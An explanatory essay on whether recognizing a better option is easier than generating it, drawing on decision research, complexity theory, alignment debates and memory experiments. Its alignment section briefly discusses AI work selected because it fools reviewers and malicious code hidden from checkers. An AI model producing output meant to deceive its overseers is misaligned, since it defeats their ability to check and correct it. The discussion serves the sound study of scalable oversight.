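# Recognizing versus generating better options in decision making

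## Four tasks that "recognizing a better option" can mean

To make a decision, a person has to think of options and then choose among them. Most research has dealt with the choosing. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013) point out in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* that experimenters usually give participants a set of options, while in ordinary life people have to think of their own, as when a traveller misses a train and has to work out how to spend the wait. A person can therefore choose sensibly from the options she thought of and still miss a better one.

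"Recognizing a better option" can mean several tasks, which differ in what the judge has to look at. Recognizing a better option seems easier than generating one, since most people have failed to think of an answer and then seen at once that it was right when somebody else supplied it. Evidence on whether it is easier comes from complexity theory, memory research, experiments on how people list their options, expert play and, more recently, tests of language models.

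A manager's machine breaks down. She turns down one dealer's offer of a replacement for 10,000 and buys the same model elsewhere for 8,000. A local workshop would have repaired the old machine for 3,000, but she never thought to ask. We assume for now that the repaired machine would have served as well as a new one, so the oversight cost the firm 5,000. An auditor, the owner, or the manager herself a year later must then judge the purchase.

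| Task | What the judge has | What the judge must do | In the machine case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two or more options | Say which is better | Choose between the purchase and the repair |
| Detection | Only the chosen option | Say whether a better one was available | Look at the 8,000 purchase and say whether the manager missed something |
| Generation | The problem, without the better option | Produce a better option | Think of the repair |
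| Certification | An option that may be the best | Establish that no better one exists | Rule out everything cheaper than the purchase or, later, than the repair |

Let *A* be the set of everything the manager could have done, *a* what she did, and *v* the value of an option. Comparison means that the judge receives some *b* and checks whether *v(b) > v(a)*. Detection means saying whether any such *b* exists in *A*, and generation means producing one. Certification means establishing that *v(b) ≤ v(a)* for every *b* in *A*.

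As defined here, certification is logically the same as answering "no" to the detection question. But a single better option is enough to justify a "yes", while justifying a "no" requires ruling out a better option anywhere in *A*. A reviewer who glances at the invoice and calls it reasonable has answered "no" to the detection question without certifying anything.

### Detecting a gap without filling it

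Once someone mentions the repair, comparison is trivial, since 3,000 is less than 8,000. The manager could compare options, as she showed by preferring 8,000 to 10,000, but her list left out the repair. O'Reilly's online edition of *Smart Choices*, a handbook on decisions, states the general rule that a chosen alternative can be no better than the best of those considered. The rejected offer may even mislead a reviewer, because it makes 8,000 look like a saving.

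A reviewer who sees only the purchase can detect the mistake in two ways. She can think of the repair herself, but then she has generated the better option and detection has saved her no work. Or she can rely on an indirect sign. For example, if she learns that similar firms spend about 3,500 when this kind of machine breaks down, she can conclude that the manager probably missed something without knowing what it was.

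Someone can know that a better option exists without knowing what it is. Halpern and Rêgo (2018), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, give the example of a family doctor who refers a patient to an oncologist. The doctor knows that the oncologist is aware of things that could help the patient, but probably doesn't know what they are. Halpern and Rêgo built a logic to express this, in which "she knows that there is something better" can be true while "there is something that she knows to be better" is false. Detection requires only that the first statement be true.

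People who review spending professionally keep lists of indirect signs. In the United States, regulators decide whether a utility may pass its costs on to customers partly by asking whether it spent the money prudently. NASUCA's *What Is Prudence?* (2026), a set of slides from an association of consumer advocates, has a page of red flags, including the absence of any pricing benchmark in the record and an analysis of alternatives that is missing, cursory or put together after the fact. These signs concern the search, and a manager who searched badly may still have found the best option by luck. NASUCA accordingly separates prudence, which includes the process, from least-cost planning, which tests whether the choice was the most economical.

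Another red flag on the same page is replacement where repair was feasible and economic. This one differs because it names the missing option, which is repair. A reviewer who checks the manager's file against this list no longer has to discover what was left out, only find out what the repair would have cost.

Benchmarks have limits. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Reviewing Compliance*, a statute on trustees, failing to match a financial index is not evidence that a trustee broke the prudent investor rule. Similar firms may likewise have spent 3,500 because their machines had milder faults. Sometimes no benchmark is available. According to Power Magazine, prudence reviews depend on comparisons, which are hard to make when products are new, suppliers are few and designs are custom-made.

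The First Circuit, a US appeals court, faced this problem in *Violet v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (1986). New England Power owned about 11 percent of a planned nuclear plant under a 1972 contract that put another company, Boston Edison, in charge and freed it from liability for anything short of a deliberate breach. Edison cancelled the project later than it should have. Rhode Island argued, among other things, that New England Power had been imprudent to accept such terms. The court accepted the regulator's view that this was speculative, since nobody had cited industry practice or expert evidence suggesting that a prudent utility could or would have insisted on more. Rhode Island's alternative was hard to compare with the actual contract because it was unclear what a properly drafted clause would have contained, or whether Edison would have signed it.

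### Ruling out everything else

Finding the repair does not show that it was the best option. A used machine might have been on sale for 2,000, or a neighbouring firm might have had spare capacity to rent. Even if the manager sincerely says she can think of nothing else, that does not rule out such options.

*Knowing that you do not know everything* (Rathke, 2026) formalizes this point. Let Ω be the set of all states of the world, and for any event *E* let *KE* be the set of states in which a person knows that *E* obtains. Rathke assumes that a person can know only what is true, so *KE* lies inside *E*. He also assumes that a person who knows something knows whatever it implies, so if *E* lies inside *F*, then *KE* lies inside *KF*. *K*Ω is then the outer limit of what the person knows, and ¬*K*Ω is whatever lies beyond it.

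She cannot know that she is missing something. By the first assumption, *K*(¬*K*Ω) lies inside ¬*K*Ω. By the second, it lies inside *K*Ω, because ¬*K*Ω is part of Ω. Those two sets have no state in common, so *K*(¬*K*Ω) is empty. It is empty whether or not anything lies beyond her knowledge, so introspection gives the same result in both cases, and Rathke concludes that she cannot tell whether she knows everything. Learning more does not help, because a manager who hears about the repair discovers that her old list was incomplete but still cannot tell whether the new one is complete.

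The result depends on dropping the standard assumption that *K*Ω = Ω, under which nothing would be beyond her knowledge. It is also hard to reconcile with the family doctor, who knows that he is missing something. Halpern and Rêgo account for him by allowing a person to be aware of the sentence "there is something I am unaware of." But the doctor relies on a fact about oncologists, which he would not have found by examining his own mind.

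Certification is possible when something other than introspection shows that the list of options is complete, as the rules of chess do for legal moves. A bound can also make certification possible, without listing the alternatives. If every way of restarting production needed a part that costs at least 2,900, then no alternative could beat the repair by more than 100.

Outside such cases, institutions mostly do without it. American environmental law requires agencies to discuss alternatives to a project, but the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. NRDC* (1978) that such a discussion is not deficient merely because it omits "every alternative device and thought conceivable by the mind of man". The First Circuit quoted the line in 1979, in a dispute over whether regulators should have compared the site of the Seabrook nuclear plant with more alternatives.

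Decision analysts use a stopping rule instead of certification. *Closing the Decision Quality Gap* (Spetzler, Winter and Meyer, 2024) treats the search for alternatives as complete when further effort is no longer worth the time or expense. This is sensible, but it requires guessing the value of options nobody has yet seen, which the economist Herbert Simon thought was often too much to ask of people. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), describes a simpler procedure he called satisficing, in which the chooser sets a level of aspiration, searches, and takes the first option that meets it. The manager may have done this. If she hoped to pay less than 9,000, the first offer was too high and she stopped at the second because it met her target. If she had hoped to pay less than 4,000, she would have had to keep looking.

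### Better on what the manager could have known

In all four tasks, "better" means better given the information available when the manager chose, regardless of how things turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988) state in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* that information available only after a decision is irrelevant to the decision's quality. They distinguish between information known only to the decision maker, only to the judge, and to both. They focus on cases where the judge knows the outcome but the decision maker did not.

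Suppose the repair had one chance in five of failing, after which the manager would have had to buy the 8,000 machine anyway. The expected cost of trying the repair first is 3,000 + 0.2 × 8,000 = 4,600. The repair is still the better choice, and it remains the better choice in the unlucky case where the firm ends up paying 11,000. (The ranking reverses only if the chance of failure exceeds five in eight.)

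A bad outcome can still be some evidence about the odds the manager faced, if the reviewer does not know them. But Baron and Hershey also note that one common complaint, that the decision maker should have considered other choices, is equally true whether things went well or badly. The manager overlooked the repair even if the new machine runs well for ten years. A bad outcome only makes people more likely to think of the complaint.

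The phrase "what the manager knew" can mislead, however, because the repair never crossed her mind. If the standard held her list of options fixed along with her facts, nobody could ever overlook anything, because 8,000 was the best choice on a list of two. The standard has to hold the facts fixed and let the list grow. The First Circuit used something like this standard when it judged prudence by what managers "knew, or could have known" when they incurred the costs. A workshop that she could have found with one phone call counts as an option, but a repair technique invented the following year does not. Other cases, such as a workshop that never advertised, depend on how much searching it was reasonable to expect, which a definition will not settle.

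### Finding a candidate and valuing it

So far the example has treated a repaired machine as equal to a new one. Without that assumption, comparing the options is no longer trivial. If the new machine lasts eight years, it costs 1,000 a year. The repair costs 1,000 a year if it lasts three years, 500 if it lasts six, and 1,500 if it lasts two, in which case the manager was right to buy the new machine. A reviewer who sees both options can now choose the wrong one, because she has to estimate how long the repaired machine will run.

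Finding a candidate and working out its value are therefore separate sources of difficulty. Simon separated them in his account of the classical model of rational choice, which requires the chooser to know all the alternatives and to know, or be able to compute, the consequences of each. A judge who is shown a candidate no longer has to find it but still has to work out its value. Nearly all the difficulty of a riddle is in finding the answer, whereas people agonize over two job offers even though there is nothing left to find.

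Generation involves both difficulties, since the judge has to produce an option that really is better. Merely having an idea is easier. Kalis and colleagues define an option as a mental representation of a candidate for action, so a person can generate an option with no chance of success, such as visiting a museum that she doesn't know will be closed that day. By this definition, the repair the manager overlooked was a possibility but never an option. Calling it an overlooked option, as people do in everyday speech, is convenient and harmless.

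### Omissions, and what a study has to show its participants

The repair is an example of an omission, something that should be present but is not. The opposite is an error of commission, something present that a reviewer can point to. The management theorist Russell Ackoff applied this distinction to companies in *Why Few Organizations Adopt Systems Thinking*, published in The Systems Thinker. Kodak committed an error of commission when it bought Sterling Drugs, which it later had to sell at a considerable loss, and an error of omission when it failed to acquire Xerox. The distinction also applies to documents, where a false figure is an error of commission and a missing fact is an error of omission.

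Ackoff complained that Western accounting records only errors of commission, so managers learn to protect themselves by doing as little as possible. If the manager had paid 10,000 with the 8,000 offer in her files, an auditor could have compared the two documents, but the option of repair left no record. Ackoff's remedy was to record every important decision, including decisions not to act, together with the assumptions behind it. That would help if the manager had written down "beyond repair" as an assumption, because somebody could then have checked it, but not with an idea that neither she nor anyone around her ever had.

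Studies of "recognition" have set their participants different tasks, so interpreting a study depends on knowing which of the four it measured. In memory experiments, the word usually refers to judging an item that the experimenter presents. When complexity theorists contrast checking a solution with finding one, the checking also starts from a candidate that somebody supplies. An experimenter who shows people both the purchase and the repair has measured comparison, and a high score doesn't show whether the same people would have noticed anything wrong with the purchase alone.

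Detection is hard to measure because the test must include some choices that nobody could have improved on, and the experimenter has to verify that no better option existed for them. If every case had a better option, a participant could answer "yes" each time and appear perceptive.

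## What complexity theory and its critics say about checking and finding

Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much computation they take. People who think that recognizing a better option is easier than generating one often cite its best-known conjecture, P ≠ NP. The conjecture is a slightly different claim, because it concerns comparison, which means checking a candidate that somebody supplies. Detection means saying whether a better option exists, and in the textbook example this is about as hard as producing one.

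### Twelve delivery routes

A driver leaves a depot, A, delivers to customers B, C, D and E, and comes back. Ten roads join the five places, with these lengths in kilometres:

| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| B | | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| C | | | 6 | 4 |
| D | | | | 7 |

She can visit the customers in 24 orders, but a route has the same length in both directions, so she has only 12 routes to compare. She currently drives A–B–C–D–E–A, which is 4 + 7 + 6 + 7 + 6 = 30 km.

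If a colleague suggests A–B–D–C–E–A, comparing the two routes takes one more sum: 4 + 5 + 6 + 4 + 6 = 25. This stays easy on a larger map, since a round trip through 1,000 places means adding 1,000 numbers. Coming up with the suggestion gets much harder, because even twenty places allow about 61 million billion routes. Some algorithms avoid listing them all, but nobody has found one that is both fast on every large map and certain to return the shortest route.

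Complexity theorists call an algorithm fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as *n*² or *n*³. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a fast algorithm can answer. NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has evidence that a fast algorithm can check. "Is there a route shorter than 30 km?" belongs to NP because a route that short is the evidence. Everything in P also belongs to NP, since a fast algorithm that can answer the question needs no evidence. The P versus NP problem is whether everything in NP also belongs to P.

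A third class, coNP, covers the questions for which every "no" has evidence of that kind. Suppose the driver has switched to the 25 km route, which is the shortest, and a sceptical owner asks whether a shorter one exists. With five places, she can prove that none does by writing out all 12 routes. With 20 places there are too many routes to write out, and nobody knows of another kind of evidence that stays short on every map. Most researchers think there is none, which would mean that NP and coNP differ. (That is a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP then coNP would equal them both.) Certification therefore poses a difficulty that generation doesn't, because a helper who knows a shorter route can convince the driver by showing it to her, but one who knows that her route is already the shortest may have no short proof of it.

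In a 1977 paper on local search for the travelling salesman problem (the usual name for the route problem), Christos Papadimitriou and Kenneth Steiglitz showed that telling whether a shorter route exists is NP-complete even when the driver already has a decent one. This means that the question belongs to NP and that a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for everything else in NP.

The proof starts from a road network with a known path that visits each place exactly once. Deciding whether the network also has a round trip that does so is NP-complete, even when such a path is known. Two places are assigned a distance of 1 if a road joins them and 2 otherwise. If a road joins the two ends of the path, it completes the round trip. Otherwise, with *n* places, the path has length *n* − 1 and returning to the start adds 2, giving a tour of length *n* + 1. A shorter tour must have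 length *n*, which is possible only if every step follows a road. So anyone who could quickly tell whether a shorter tour exists could quickly tell whether the network has such a round trip.

Papadimitriou and Steiglitz used this to show the limits of local search, in which a dispatcher makes small changes to a route and stops when none of them helps. In our example, swapping C and D is enough to turn the 30 km route into the 25 km one. If some quickly searchable set of changes always contained an improvement whenever a route was not the best, trying them all would quickly detect whether a better route existed. Unless P = NP, that is impossible, so every local search that can check its changes quickly must sometimes stop at a route that is not the best.

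Most researchers believe P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still listed the question as unsolved on 28 November 2026. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, describes a public attempt by AI agents that had produced hundreds of computer-checked intermediate results within a day but no answer.

Related questions have seen faster progress. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a counterpart of P ≠ NP about computing polynomials by addition and multiplication. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that Varun Kanade, an Oxford researcher, thinks P versus NP itself will still need new methods. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog by the theorists Lance Fortnow and William Gasarch, reported that in October 2026 OpenAI had proved the exponential-time hypothesis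 false. Under that hypothesis, a standard NP-complete problem about satisfying logical conditions would take exponentially long in the worst case. Its refutation makes the gap between checking and finding narrower than many had assumed, but does not close it.

### Turning a detector into a generator

A driver who can find a shorter route whenever one exists can also tell whether one exists. Less obviously, the ability to tell whether one exists can be used to find it. Suppose she has a machine that reliably determines whether any road map contains a route shorter than 30 km. The machine doesn't show the route, but if there is one, she can find it by removing roads from the map and running the machine again.

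She tells the machine that a road is closed and asks again. If a route under 30 km still exists, she leaves the road closed. If not, every remaining short route must have used that road, so she reopens it and moves on to the next.

| Road she closes | Is there still a route under 30 km? | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | No | Reopens it |
| A–C | Yes | Leaves it closed |
| A–D | Yes | Leaves it closed |
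| A–E | No | Reopens it |
| B–C | Yes | Leaves it closed |
| B–D | No | Reopens it |
| B–E | Yes | Leaves it closed |
| C–D | No | Reopens it |
| C–E | No | Reopens it |
| D–E | Yes | Leaves it closed |

The five open roads are A–B, B–D, C–D, C–E and A–E, which together make the 25 km route. No unnecessary road can stay open, because the machine would have answered "yes" when she closed it. A map of *n* places has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 roads, so at most ten answers are enough for five places and 190 for twenty. (With five places she might as well have listed the 12 routes. With twenty, 190 questions are a bargain.)

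This gives her a better route, though not necessarily the best. If she had closed A–E first, the machine would have answered "yes" because the 28 km route A–B–D–E–C–A would still have been open, and she would have ended up with that one. She could then ask about routes under 28 km and find the 25 km route in the same way. When she asks about routes under 25 km, the machine answers "no", so she knows that no route is shorter than hers. Complexity theorists call this kind of procedure a search-to-decision reduction.

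So for this problem, a reliable way to detect whether a shorter route exists can be used to generate one. If generating a shorter route is hard in general, detecting that one exists must be hard too. The usual appeal to P ≠ NP leaves this out. Checking the colleague's 25 km suggestion is easy because the colleague has already found the route.

The reduction works only if the detector can also answer for altered problems. Once the driver closes A–B, the machine has to judge a map on which her own 30 km route is impossible. An indirect sign, such as the 3,500 that firms like the manager's typically spent, does not cover altered problems. The figure does not show what those firms would have spent with no workshop nearby, so nobody can use it to narrow down the options. Detection that relies on a benchmark like this can take less work than generation, but it is also less reliable.

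An unreliable detector's errors add up. If each answer has a 90 percent chance of being right and the errors are independent, ten answers will all be right only about 35 percent of the time, and 190 answers almost never will. Asking each question several times helps only if the machine does not keep repeating the same mistake. She would still notice the failure, since the open roads would not form a route under 30 km.

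### Knowing that something exists without finding it

Some facts allow perfectly reliable detection without generation. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, uses factoring to illustrate how checking can be easier than finding: if someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes, anyone can check the factors in a split second, but recovering them is practically impossible. Yet a computer can quickly tell that the product *has* factors. By a theorem of Fermat, if *p* is a prime greater than 2, then dividing 2^(*p* − 1) by *p* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, and nothing in the calculation points to 7 × 13. (Some composite numbers pass this test, but better tests catch them all.)

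Here too, someone who could reliably learn whether 91 has a factor between 2 and 50, then between 2 and 25, and so on, would soon find the factor 7. A test for primes cannot answer those questions, because it only shows whether a number has any factor other than 1 and itself.

The board game Hex is another example. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagons, each trying to connect her own pair of opposite sides, and the game cannot end in a draw. John Nash proved that the first player can always win. Suppose, for contradiction, that the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could put a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy herself, as if she were second. If the strategy required the cell where her extra stone stood, she could put another stone anywhere, because an extra stone never hurts in Hex. Both players would then be able to force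 a win, which is impossible. So the second player has no winning strategy, and since there are no draws, the first player has one.

This argument, known as strategy stealing, proves that a winning first move exists without identifying it. Anatole Beck later proved that opening in a sharp corner of the board loses. A reviewer who sees a player open there therefore knows that she had a better move, even on a board so large that nobody knows which move it was. The reviewer cannot find it by applying strategy stealing to each opening in turn, because the argument relies on the symmetry of an empty board and fails once a stone is down.

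### Bounds on what the driver could have missed

Even without a detector, the driver can sometimes work out how much a better route could save her. She can draw a circle around each place, with a radius of 3.5 km for A, 0.5 for B, 1.5 for C, 4.5 for D and 2.5 for E. Every road is at least as long as the sum of the radii at its two ends. For instance, D–E is 7 km long, and 4.5 + 2.5 = 7. Every route enters and leaves each place, so it covers each radius twice and cannot be shorter than 2 × (3.5 + 0.5 + 1.5 + 4.5 + 2.5) = 25 km.

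If the owner is driving the 30 km route, she now knows that it is at most 5 km longer than the shortest route. It may already be the shortest, because a lower bound can be less than the length of every real route. If she is driving the 25 km route, the radii prove that no route is shorter. She can check all ten roads in a minute without considering any other routes.

These radii are a solution to a dual problem. In linear programming, which minimizes a cost subject to linear constraints, every problem has a dual whose solutions give lower bounds on the cost. The duality theorem guarantees that the best of these bounds equals the lowest achievable cost, whenever there is one. So if a decision can be written as a linear program, its best option always has a short proof that it is the best.

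Routes don't fit this form exactly, because a driver cannot use half a road. The best set of radii can therefore give a bound below the length of the shortest route. This happens when the places form two distant clusters, because the circles don't account for the travel between them. Researchers have to add further constraints to close the gap.

Proving that a solution is the best one can take a great deal of work. In 2006 David Applegate and colleagues used about 136 years of processor time to prove that a tour of 85,900 points, from a chip design problem, was the shortest possible. Keld Helsgaun's search program had already found the tour.

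### Programs that halt and piles of sand

Much of the argument about what this implies outside mathematics has taken place among AI alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend. They care because, if checking is easier than finding, people could give an AI system work they cannot do themselves and still judge the results.

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), John Wentworth, one of these researchers, disputed the general claim. NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so he argued that P ≠ NP shows only that verification is easier than generation for problems where verification is easy, which is a much less impressive claim. His counterexample was programs that halt, or eventually stop running. Anyone can write one, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts.

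In Wentworth's counterexample, the generator can choose a trivial program, but the verifier must handle any program. This compares an easy case of generation with the hardest cases of verification. The driver can't choose an easy problem, because somebody else gives her the map. If she could choose the map, she could place her customers around a circle, where the shortest route obviously follows the edge. Wentworth's example still shows that a judge may be unable to tell how good a candidate is, however easily somebody else produced it.

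One commenter replied with an analogy to a pile of sand. An easy way to make a pile more than six inches tall is to make it twelve inches tall. If someone else presents a pile of 6.0000001 inches, checking it takes precise instruments and some philosophical clarification of what "tall" means. But a judge can ask for a taller pile instead of measuring that one. In the same way, she can reject any program that does not obviously halt.

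This is a good answer when the judge can send work back and easily checked solutions exist. It is less helpful to a reviewer looking for an overlooked option, because she sees only the chosen one. She can reject a purchase that comes without a proper analysis of alternatives, but this does not tell her whether a better option existed. Rejection can also cause the mistake she is looking for. If the manager refuses every repair because she cannot verify how long the machine will last afterwards, she will sometimes turn down the better option.

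One reply in defence of Wentworth's position was that verification becomes hard when an adversary chooses what the verifier sees. On this view, reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. If reviewers faced a death sentence for missing one, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The response was that nobody would be competent to write papers under those rules either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching errors.

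They then argued about software security. It is very hard to tell whether a program has a vulnerability, but usually easy to confirm one that someone points out. This made the commenter who had raised the sand pile optimistic, because one AI system could look for flaws in another's work. He had looked at results from the Underhanded C contest, whose entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognize the attacks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Another commenter objected that fixing one reported problem after another never establishes that the code is safe.

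Both were right, but about different tasks. A reported vulnerability is a candidate that a judge can check by running the attack, so the optimist has the better argument about reported flaws. Certifying that a system is safe requires showing that it has no vulnerabilities anywhere, and his evidence does not show how many flaws went unreported.

One comment corrected Wentworth on the theory. If a verifier may use any valid method of proof, verifying an answer can never be harder than solving the question, because the verifier can ignore the proof and solve the question herself. This guarantee is modest, since she may still have to do the whole job again.

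### Refrigerators and sore necks

Wentworth returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), which contrasts his views with those of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. His examples are objects in his house, such as his refrigerator, desk and keyboard. He expects that if he picked one at random and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find it bad in ways he had not noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Because buyers don't notice such defects, manufacturers have little reason to remove them.

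The refrigerator example is much closer to detection than the halting example is. The buyer has the refrigerator in front of her but not the better one that somebody could have built. In an exchange under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth described a desk that left him with a sore neck. He had adjusted to the screen without thinking, and the pain came hours later. It clearly showed that something was wrong, but he had to look into it to find the cause. His broader point was that people can easily delegate the properties they know how to check, but these do not include everything they care about.

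The household examples are weak evidence about how often this happens. Wentworth reported an expectation, not a survey of products, and one commenter had the opposite experience, discovering more clever features in popular products the more he learned about them. Another objected that Wentworth had changed the claim from whether verification is *easier than generation* to whether it is *easy*. Unnoticed flaws in a refrigerator matter to the original claim only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing them, which it clearly wouldn't be. A third commenter pointed out that he could tell his water bottle was watertight without having any idea how to make one.

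This objection holds for a buyer who would otherwise have to build everything herself. It is weaker for a firm's owner who wants to know whether the manager missed something, because it doesn't help the owner that detection is easier than generation if the reviewer can do neither. Wentworth made a similar point about AI. If people need a system to have some property in order to survive it, and that property is hard to verify, being able to verify many other properties does not solve the problem.

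Commenters also disagreed about whether complexity theory applies to choosing a refrigerator. One argued that most real-world problems lie outside NP, since he could not write down a formal test for whether a refrigerator was the best one by his own long-term values. Even a proof would not help, because he could not tell whether it made the right assumptions about those values. Another replied that choosing a refrigerator is not yet a problem in the complexity theorist's sense, and that the difficulty was not a shortage of computing power. If the buyer could write down a quickly computable formula for the value of each model, the problem would be easy to solve by computing every value and picking the model with the highest.

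The reply is right as long as the buyer has a manageable list. P versus NP concerns only the driver's difficulty, which is having too many routes to examine despite knowing exactly how to value each one. The refrigerator buyer can get a list from any shop but doesn't know how to value the refrigerators on it. The manager could value her options well enough, but the one she needed was not on her list.

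### Leike's case for easier evaluation

The best-known statement of the optimistic view is Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), written while he worked on alignment at OpenAI. One of his reasons for optimism was that evaluation is easier than generation, which he called a very general principle. Besides P ≠ NP, he cited sports, where spectators can tell who is winning even if they could never play at that level, and smartphones, which are far easier to compare than to build. He also cited jobs, since companies could not practically spend as much time assessing employees as the employees spend working.

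Leike's numbers came from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that had two committees review the same papers. He estimated that writing such a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while four three-hour reviews take 12. The committees still agreed on whether to accept a paper 77 percent of the time.

That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree on 62.5 percent of them, mostly by rejecting the same ones. The reviews do contain information, as Leike says, but two committees can agree and both be wrong if they share a blind spot. The committees also judged only the papers submitted to them, and did not have to say whether the researchers had overlooked a better experiment.

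The other examples have the same limitation. A scoreboard shows who is winning, but not whether the losing side missed a better play ten minutes earlier. A shopper comparing two phones doesn't have to detect that a third company sells a better one. Leike's examples are good evidence that comparing options is usually easier than generating them, but they provide little evidence about detecting that a better one exists.

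Leike acknowledged that evaluating is sometimes harder than generating. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a scribble is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than recognizing that encrypted data contains one. He also warned that evaluation could be much harder when somebody designs the work to deceive, or when the evaluator cannot test it. If a program might contain malicious code, the reviewer cannot just run it, and rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

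In a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) came closer to separating comparison from detection. He said that if someone tells him which line of code contains a bug and which input triggers it, he can check the claim much more easily than he could have found the bug. He proposed that AI assistants supply such hints, but acknowledged that they might not find every problem. He also suggested an experiment in which evaluators see either an original answer or a version with a planted flaw, but never both, and have to say which one they have. He said that seeing both would make the task quite easy, but that evaluators usually can't do this in practice.

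Leike's main claim was that alignment research itself is easier to evaluate than to produce, so people could safely have AI systems do much of it. A comment under *A minimal viable product for alignment*, which discusses an earlier version of his proposal, warned that selecting strategies because they look promising to a reviewer also selects strategies that fool the reviewer. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that errors can go undetected even if the AI is not trying to hide them, because much of the research consists of what they call fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Carlsmith takes a middle position in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He is more optimistic about research that people can evaluate by experiment or formal proof than about conceptual work, and hopes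 that progress on the former will help with the latter.

Carlsmith's distinction seems more useful than a general claim that checking is or isn't easier than finding. A reviewer can check an experiment or a proof, but may miss a flaw in a conceptual argument if it leaves out a consideration that neither the reviewer nor the author has thought of.

### Wei's conditions for easy verification

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei says that checking an answer is easier than finding one for some tasks, but as hard or harder for others. A completed Sudoku is much quicker to check than to solve. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Someone can propose a new diet, such as eating only bison and broccoli, in a moment, but testing it takes years.

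What Wei calls the verifier's law is that the ease of training an AI system to solve a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He gives five conditions:

- people agree on what a good solution is
- anyone can verify a given solution within seconds
- many solutions can go through verification at the same time
- the result of verification closely tracks the quality of the solution
- solutions can be ranked by quality, not only marked right or wrong

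Route planning meets all five. Wei has in mind training by reinforcement learning, in which a system makes many attempts and learns from the score of each one, so it needs fast and accurate scores. He also predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. This forecast is consistent with the complexity results, because a system can become very good at finding short routes without being fast and exact on every possible map. Whether language models check answers better than they produce them is a separate question that has to be settled by experiment.

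All five conditions make it easy to compare solutions that somebody has already proposed. When they hold, detection can become easy too, because a computer can generate thousands of alternatives and keep the best. One of Wei's examples is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better solutions to problems such as fitting 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. Finding a smaller one proves that the old solution was not the best, but a better solution may still exist if the search finds nothing.

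Wei also observes that people can make verification easier by preparing for it. With an answer key, anyone can mark a mathematics competition, and with good test cases, a programmer can check code without reading it closely. In both cases somebody did the hard work beforehand. The author of the answer key, for example, had to solve the problems. For a decision like the manager's, the nearest equivalent is a list of options that people often overlook, such as repair, and somebody had to think of those options first.

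### Worst cases and ordinary decisions

Results about NP-completeness concern the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no algorithm can be both fast and correct on every map as maps grow without limit. These results don't establish how hard a particular map or a typical one is. The driver with four customers can quickly try all 12 routes, and Applegate and colleagues certified an optimal tour of 85,900 points even though the general problem is NP-complete. An auditor therefore cannot conclude from the theory that detecting a missed option in her particular case must be as hard as generating it.

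*Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, separates the formal conjecture from the looser idea that people can efficiently compute whatever they can efficiently verify. It argues that advances in AI and computing have already delivered most of the good consequences people expected from P = NP, although the formal question remains open. In practice, generating good options may therefore become much easier even if P ≠ NP.

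Complexity theory can also make a task look easier than it is. A problem is in P if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than a polynomial in the problem's size, but the constants may still be large, and a person may not be able to solve it in her head. Adding up the length of a route is easy only because somebody has measured the roads, and people comparing ordinary options usually don't have such numbers.

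Most importantly, every result here assumes that the problem already defines what counts as an option. The map determines all 12 of the driver's routes, including any she had not considered, but no such map listed everything the manager could have done about her broken machine. Even a proof that P = NP that came with a fast algorithm would not have helped her, because she would have run the algorithm on the two offers she had, and the result would have been to pay 8,000.

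## Recognition and recall in memory experiments

The manager presumably knew that workshops repair machines, so she only had to think of the idea when her machine broke down, not invent it. Psychologists have long studied lapses of this kind, mostly with lists of words. In the usual experiment, people study a list and then take one of two tests. On a recall test, they write down the words they remember. On a recognition test, they see the list words mixed with new ones and pick out those they studied.

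People usually score higher on recognition tests than on recall tests. Tulving (1968), in *When is recall higher than recognition?*, gives the two standard explanations: a recognition test leaves fewer answers to choose from, and partial knowledge is often enough to pass it. The difference can be large. Strong tested people's recognition of 20-word lists and found that they could rarely recall any of the words a few minutes later. However, they had not been trying to memorize the words for recall, so the comparison favored recognition.

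### A fairer comparison

Freund, Brelsford and Atkinson (1969), in *Recognition vs. Recall*, compared the two kinds of test on more equal terms. Eleven Stanford students learned to pair nonsense syllables with digits from 1 to 9, going through 54 pairs ten times in a session. On a recall test, students saw a syllable and typed its digit. On a recognition test, they saw the syllable and chose between the correct digit and one other. For a third of the pairs, the students did not know while studying which test would come next.

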